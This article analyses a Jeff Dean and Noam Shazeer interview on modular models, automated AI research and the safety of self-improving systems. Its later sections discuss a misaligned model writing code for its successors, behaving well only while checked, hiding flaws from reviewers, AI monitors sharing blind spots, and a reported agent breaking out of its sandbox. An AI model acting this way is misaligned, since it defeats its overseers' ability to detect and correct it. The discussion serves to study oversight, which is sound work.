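Google already had much of the software for the modular model. Dean had been outlining the plan for years under the name Pathways, which is also the name of the system that coordinates the chips during Gemini's training. He said the system could support a "twisty, weird model with asynchronous updates to different pieces", but that Gemini was "not making use of some of its capabilities yet". He wanted evidence that the modular approach was better before changing that.

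### What smaller models show

Researchers outside Google have since produced some, including on whether experts specialise in the way Dean described, with one part of the model good at maths and another at cat pictures. Shazeer remembered that the experts in the 2017 model were easy to understand, and that one got words for cylindrical objects. But Wang and colleagues found that experts in standard models specialise mostly in things like prepositions and punctuation. When they kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject, scores fell by about 10 percentage points.

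They fixed this by restricting all the tokens in a document to a shared pool of experts, such as 32 out of 128. Documents tend to stick to one subject, so groups of experts came to specialise in subjects, and keeping a quarter of the experts lowered scores by only about 1 point. The full model was slightly worse than a standard one at school maths problems (12.0% against 13.9%) but about equal on a broad test of knowledge. Useful modules can therefore form, but only if the training encourages them.

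*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) tested Dean's idea of private modules fairly directly. It started with a model trained on public text and trained seven more experts separately, each on a dataset standing in for a private collection. Each new expert was trained alongside a frozen copy of the public one, so that they would all work with the same model. Adding these experts raised the average score from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

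In a smaller test with four experts, the modular model, which kept the data apart, scored 47.8. A model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5 with twice the computation, but joint training with equal computation and half the data scored 46.3. A private module can still leak some of its data. Given the start of documents from the maths collection, the combined model reproduced 0.7% of them nearly word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them. Shi and colleagues recommend extra protection for sensitive data.

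The closest test of Dean's 100 teams is by Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They took a finished seven-billion-parameter chatbot, trained separate experts for maths, code, tool use and safety, and joined them with a new router. They compared the result with retraining on everything together:

| | Original model | Separate experts | Full retraining |
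|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.6 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Code | 11.8 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Chat | 48.9 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| Overall, including knowledge and reasoning | 31.3 | 49.1 | 50.5 |

The modular version performed nearly as well overall and took much less training to extend. If 100 teams add one module each, and Google retrains on everything so far after each addition, it does 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 modules' worth of training. Training each module only once takes 100 modules' worth, plus a little for the router.

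But adding the new experts lowered the model's chat score by 10 points. The experts also weren't fully independent. Freezing all the shared parts, as Shi and colleagues had done, made the experts much worse at this later stage of training, so Morrison and colleagues let some experts change the shared parts and then averaged the results. That worked with four experts, but nobody knows whether it would work with 100.

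Google's own researchers have also worked on continual learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes a "continuum memory system", in which some parts of a network update more often than others, and a way to adapt an already trained model so that it keeps learning. It doesn't involve separate teams adding modules. The three outside projects used experts that were all the same size, so they didn't test Dean's idea of experts that differ in compute by a factor of 1,000.

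It is hard to tell whether Gemini has moved in this direction. In the July 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google confirmed that it uses a mixture of experts, Pathways, synchronous training and distillation, all of which Dean and Shazeer had described. Google did not disclose how many parameters or experts the models have, whether the experts differ in size, or whether any team trained a module separately.

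## AI that speeds up AI research, and how to keep it safe

Much of Dean's plan for a less regular model has yet to be invented, and Shazeer said they would need "a million automated researchers" to do it. Patel replied that the model would then be working out how to build a better one. Much of the interview is about how fast such a loop could run and what would happen if something went wrong in it.

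AI research suits this kind of automation because most ideas fail. Shazeer said that if you're brilliant, and have a brilliant idea that is certain to work, it has a 2% chance of working. If ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

An automated researcher doesn't have to be brilliant. If only one in 500 of its ideas works, it needs to try about 1,000 to have the same 87% chance of finding one that does. But each test has to use little computing. Dean suggested trying 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale and then scaling up the promising ones. The small tests alone would use as much computing as 100 full-scale runs, which is a lot. Shazeer wasn't worried, because he thought a top lab had about a million times as much computing power as it took to train the original Transformer.

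Patel tried some numbers for the whole field. Suppose the world's AI researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding something as important as the Transformer, and automation makes the research community a thousand times larger. If breakthroughs rise in proportion, there will be

0.1 × 1,000 = 100 a year

or about two a week. "Maybe," Shazeer said. "Sounds potentially good."

It is generous to assume that breakthroughs grow in proportion to the number of researchers. Researchers often have the same idea, and if a thousand times as many shared the same chips, each would have a thousandth as much computing power. If breakthroughs grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, there would be about three a year, still some 30 times the rate Patel started from.

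Dean imagined a more modest version, in which researchers would get through ideas 100 times faster by "gently steering" an automated search instead of looking after each experiment themselves. He said this would matter because better algorithms and data contribute at least as much to each new generation of models as bigger hardware does.

### What stays slow

Shazeer said the "N = 1" experiments at the largest scale don't speed up. Dean's remedy was more and better hardware, but chips also take a long time to develop. He said about 150 people spend 12 to 18 months designing one, and the manufacturer, TSMC, then takes three to five months to make it. The most advanced manufacturing processes are getting slower because the chips have more layers of metal.

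Dean wanted a few people and an automated search to design chips. A chip takes 22 months, with 18 for design and four for manufacturing. Cutting design to one month would shorten the total to five months, making the cycle 4.4 times as fast. Even instant design would make it only 5.5 times as fast, unless manufacturing sped up too. Faster design would still help the designers, who would have to look only six to nine months ahead instead of two years or more.

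Patel described a sequence in which one generation of Gemini takes two years, and the next jumps of the same size take six months, three months and then one month. New chips couldn't arrive that often, and a month is also shorter than the three-to-five-month training run he had in mind. But as Dean pointed out, better algorithms can run on existing chips, so chip manufacturing limits only part of the feedback loop.

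Patel asked whether it was possible that capabilities would explode as AI approached and passed the top of the human range. Shazeer answered "Quite possibly," agreeing only that it could happen. He later went further, saying that he had stopped cleaning his garage because he was waiting for the robots, and that he expected a lot of acceleration.

### From ten steps to a thousand

Dean said "Yeah" to the same question and then described what he wanted from the next few generations of models. The models of late 2024 could break a problem into about ten steps and get everything right 80% of the time. He wanted later models to handle 100 to 1,000 steps and get everything right 90% of the time.

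That sounds like a small rise in reliability, but it's enormous. If every step has the same chance *p* of going right, and one error ruins the task, the chance of finishing *n* steps is pⁿ. Solving for *p* gives the error rate that each target allows:

| Steps in the task | Success on the whole task | Errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 1 in 45 |
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 950 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 9,500 |

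Without improvement, the model would finish a 100-step task 11% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in five billion attempts. The error rate per step has to fall by a factor of about 21 for the shorter task and 210 for the longer one.

A model can also notice and correct its mistakes, which makes the target easier to reach. If it made errors as often as before but caught and fixed 95% of them, it could complete a 100-step task 90% of the time. To match that rate over 1,000 steps, it would have to fix 99.5%. Much therefore depends on how well models check their own work, which Shazeer was also counting on for safety.

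Dean expected to get there in two or three generations. Gemini 2 had just come out, and Google is now on Gemini 4. The report by 张 on Dean's July 2026 interview at Y Combinator contains evidence for and against that forecast. Dean said that in some fields, with a strong enough model, agents can run for days or weeks and finish very complex work, such as rewriting software from scratch in another programming language. A week is about 1,000 times as long as the ten minutes he had talked about in 2024, when he described a system that might go off for that long and come back after five minutes with a question.

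But Dean also said agents commonly go off track after 30 or 40 steps. If that means half of them have failed by step 35, they make an error about every 50 steps, which is hardly better than the 2024 figure. The comparison is rough, because Dean didn't define a step and the steps may be much bigger now. The long runs probably succeed because the agents get tests along the way. Dean said translating software works well because the original code is a very clear specification.

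### How much of the loop is running

Dean said in the interview that AI was generating 25% of the characters going into Google's code base, with people overseeing it. AI's share had reached 50% of new code by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, with engineers approving its work, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). For comparison, technology professionals surveyed by the company Sonar estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025.

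The share of code that people write at Google has therefore fallen from 75% to 25%. This could mean that people write as much as before and the company's total output has tripled, or that total output is unchanged and people write a third as much. The percentage also doesn't show whether any extra code is useful. Pichai has since lost interest in this measure. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported in October that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead.

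Dean made a bolder forecast in May 2025, at an event run by the investment firm Sequoia. Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* summarises it as AI at the level of a junior engineer within a year. When his host said that some AI agents seemed "a little bit vaporware", Dean agreed that agents could do some of what people do on a computer "but not most things", though he thought the path to improvement was reasonably clear.

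Fourteen months later he told Y Combinator that this had basically come true, depending on how you define a junior engineer. He said he had underestimated how quickly models would get better at more complex tasks. He was judging his own forecast, and "junior engineer" is vague enough to make it easy to call the forecast correct. Still, an agent that can work for days on a rewrite is a large advance on the 2024 example that impressed him, in which an experimental Gemini model wrote a simple database program from a one-paragraph request.

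He had also told Patel that within a year or two a researcher might be able to name an idea from a paper, suggest a variation, and have the system write the experimental code. The researcher would review the code and say "run that". His new company is trying to automate the whole sequence.

Discovery Loop describes research as a cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, examining the results and trying again. It plans to automate the entire cycle and run thousands of experiments in parallel. It plans to start with machine learning and use the results to improve its own technology first. Jacobs and Dean's *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop* reproduces the announcement, in which Dean said the rapid feedback from being "our own first customers" was the way to build something amazing.

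One of the founders, Quoc Le, worked on an earlier version of this idea called neural architecture search, in which one model designs others and learns from how well they perform. Dean told an audience at Stanford in August that a later product of this work, the Evolved Transformer, was about 30% more efficient than the original, according to 钛媒体's *Jeff Dean离职谷歌首次亮相回答* (2026). Dean now wants to shorten experiments that take a day or a week to a minute or an hour. The system would estimate how valuable each experiment is and how much computing it needs, then choose which to run next.

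Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, announced on 2 December that the company had raised $1.2 billion, employed 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. That is about 42 a day since August. He also wrote that its staff were at least ten times as productive as people he had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he didn't list. He didn't say how many of the loops improved anything, or by how much, so the loop exists but outsiders can't yet tell how strong it is. Dean predicted that in 2027 machine learning systems would fully automate breaking down problems, running the experiments and combining the results.

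### A mistake that can't be patched

Patel thought a loop like this changed what a safety failure would mean. If AI improves slowly over two decades, a company can release a model that spreads misinformation, notice the problem, and fix the training. In a fast loop, the two years between Gemini 4 and Gemini 5 could be "the most important years in human history". If the model that starts the loop is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, it would write code for its successors to further those aims. A couple of years later, there would be millions of copies of an AI that programs as well as Dean, and it may be too late to retrain it.

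Shazeer agreed that more powerful systems call for more care. Dean placed himself between people who expect AI to overwhelm us and people who see nothing to worry about. He thought both groups were too passive because they treat AI's path as something that just happens. As an alternative, he cited a paper he had helped write, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024). As he summarised it, people should steer AI towards uses like education and healthcare, and use policy and technical safeguards to steer it away from a computer taking over with unlimited control.

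Dean saw keeping such AI safe as an engineering problem and compared it to aircraft software, which has a good safety record despite the risks. Patel answered that nobody puts a 737 in a box with a lot of computing power and gets version 1,000 back a couple of years later.

Patel could have pressed this point harder. Aviation achieved its safety record partly by learning from accidents. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software that relied on a faulty sensor pushed their noses down. Regulators grounded the model, and Boeing changed the software. In Patel's scenario, there may be no chance to correct the system after a failure.

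Aircraft engineers also trace safety-critical code back to written requirements, and nobody can do that for the billions of parameters in a neural network. Elsewhere in the interview, Dean praised Anthropic research that found a feature inside a language model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. But he doubted that developers necessarily needed this kind of understanding, and said they don't have to care what every neuron in Gemini does as long as the overall output is good. That is reasonable for a chatbot that makes ordinary mistakes. But a misaligned model could produce good output for as long as people were checking it, so understanding what happens inside the model matters a great deal for Patel's problem.

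### Who checks the work

Patel said that a million copies of "an evil version of you" would be really bad, perhaps worse than anything short of nuclear war. Dean asked, "Where do we get the training data?" Patel then asked, more practically, what test Google would want to run before it let Gemini 4 help write the code for later models.

Dean said a person should stay in charge. The system would explore research ideas and collect results, and people would decide whether each change goes into the core code base, so the model could improve itself "with human oversight." He didn't name a test. He said the problem wasn't easy, but he thought it could be solved.

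Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, was closer to an answer. It sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and AI research is one of the areas it covers. Dean instead mentioned Google's AI principles, which he called "a pretty nice framework" for weighing trade-offs. Google rewrote those principles on 4 February 2025, after the recording and eight days before the interview came out. The rewrite dropped a list of uses Google would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

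A company of Google's size could easily afford human approval. Suppose a million automated researchers each try one idea a day and 2% of the ideas work. People would then have 20,000 changes to review each day, which at ten minutes each is a full day's work for about 420 reviewers. But ten minutes may be enough only to see that a change improves the model, not to find a flaw that a very capable system has deliberately hidden, so a person's approval without help becomes less reliable as the system improves.

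Shazeer proposed getting that help from AI. He said that analysing text seems easier than generating it, so language models that examine the output of language models would solve many of these control problems. He added that Google had a business reason to get good at this, because safety often limits what it can release.

Checking an answer is easier than finding it in many cases. It takes a while to find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but only seconds to confirm that 83 and 97 do. Speculative decoding, in which a big model checks a small one's draft, relies on something similar. But in speculative decoding the checker is the stronger model, and a correct token is the one it would have chosen itself. In Patel's scenario, the system being checked may be at least as capable as the checker, and "harmless" has no definition that a computer can apply. A single successful run can prove that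 a program does what it should, but not that it never does anything else.

Even so, an imperfect checker could be very useful. Suppose it catches 99% of harmful changes, each independently of the others. If a misaligned system tries 100 times, the chance that at least one harmful change gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The checker has a 99% chance of catching the first attempt. If people then stop the system and investigate, it can't make the other 99. A company that only rejects the change and lets the system continue loses most of this benefit.

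Patel objected that AI would eventually write and train the checkers too. That would undermine the assumption that the checkers are independent. If a checker inherits a blind spot from the system that built it, the 1% it misses won't be random, and the same kind of harmful change will get through every time. Shazeer replied that models would check other systems as well as themselves, and repeated that recognising something is easier than producing it. Using models with different origins should help, but only if they don't share the blind spot, and he offered no evidence about how often they do.

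Patel had asked about a bad model helping to build its own successor inside the company, but by the end of the exchange Dean and Shazeer were talking about bad customers. Dean said that offering a model through an API lets a company watch how people use it and set limits. Shazeer wanted to restrict users as little as possible, but said that letting somebody create a million evil software engineers would hurt people, so "I'm against that." Limits on customers don't apply to a model working inside the company, and Patel moved on to lighter topics without returning to his question.

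Dean faced a similar question at Stanford in August 2026, two days after his departure from Google became public. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a real case in which an AI agent under evaluation broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. 钛媒体 reported that Dean called most uses of such models positive but acknowledged that their ability to find software vulnerabilities helps attackers as well as defenders. He said part of the answer lay outside technology, and that society should use laws and regulation to state clearly what it doesn't want models to do.

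Dean's company, Discovery Loop, now has to decide how much human approval to require. It runs 42 loops a day and has 43 employees, so somebody could still look at every result. Dean wrote in December that the company's infrastructure gives it "complete control" over how people and agents write code changes. He said it also lets the company improve its systems automatically, but not whether a person approves each change.
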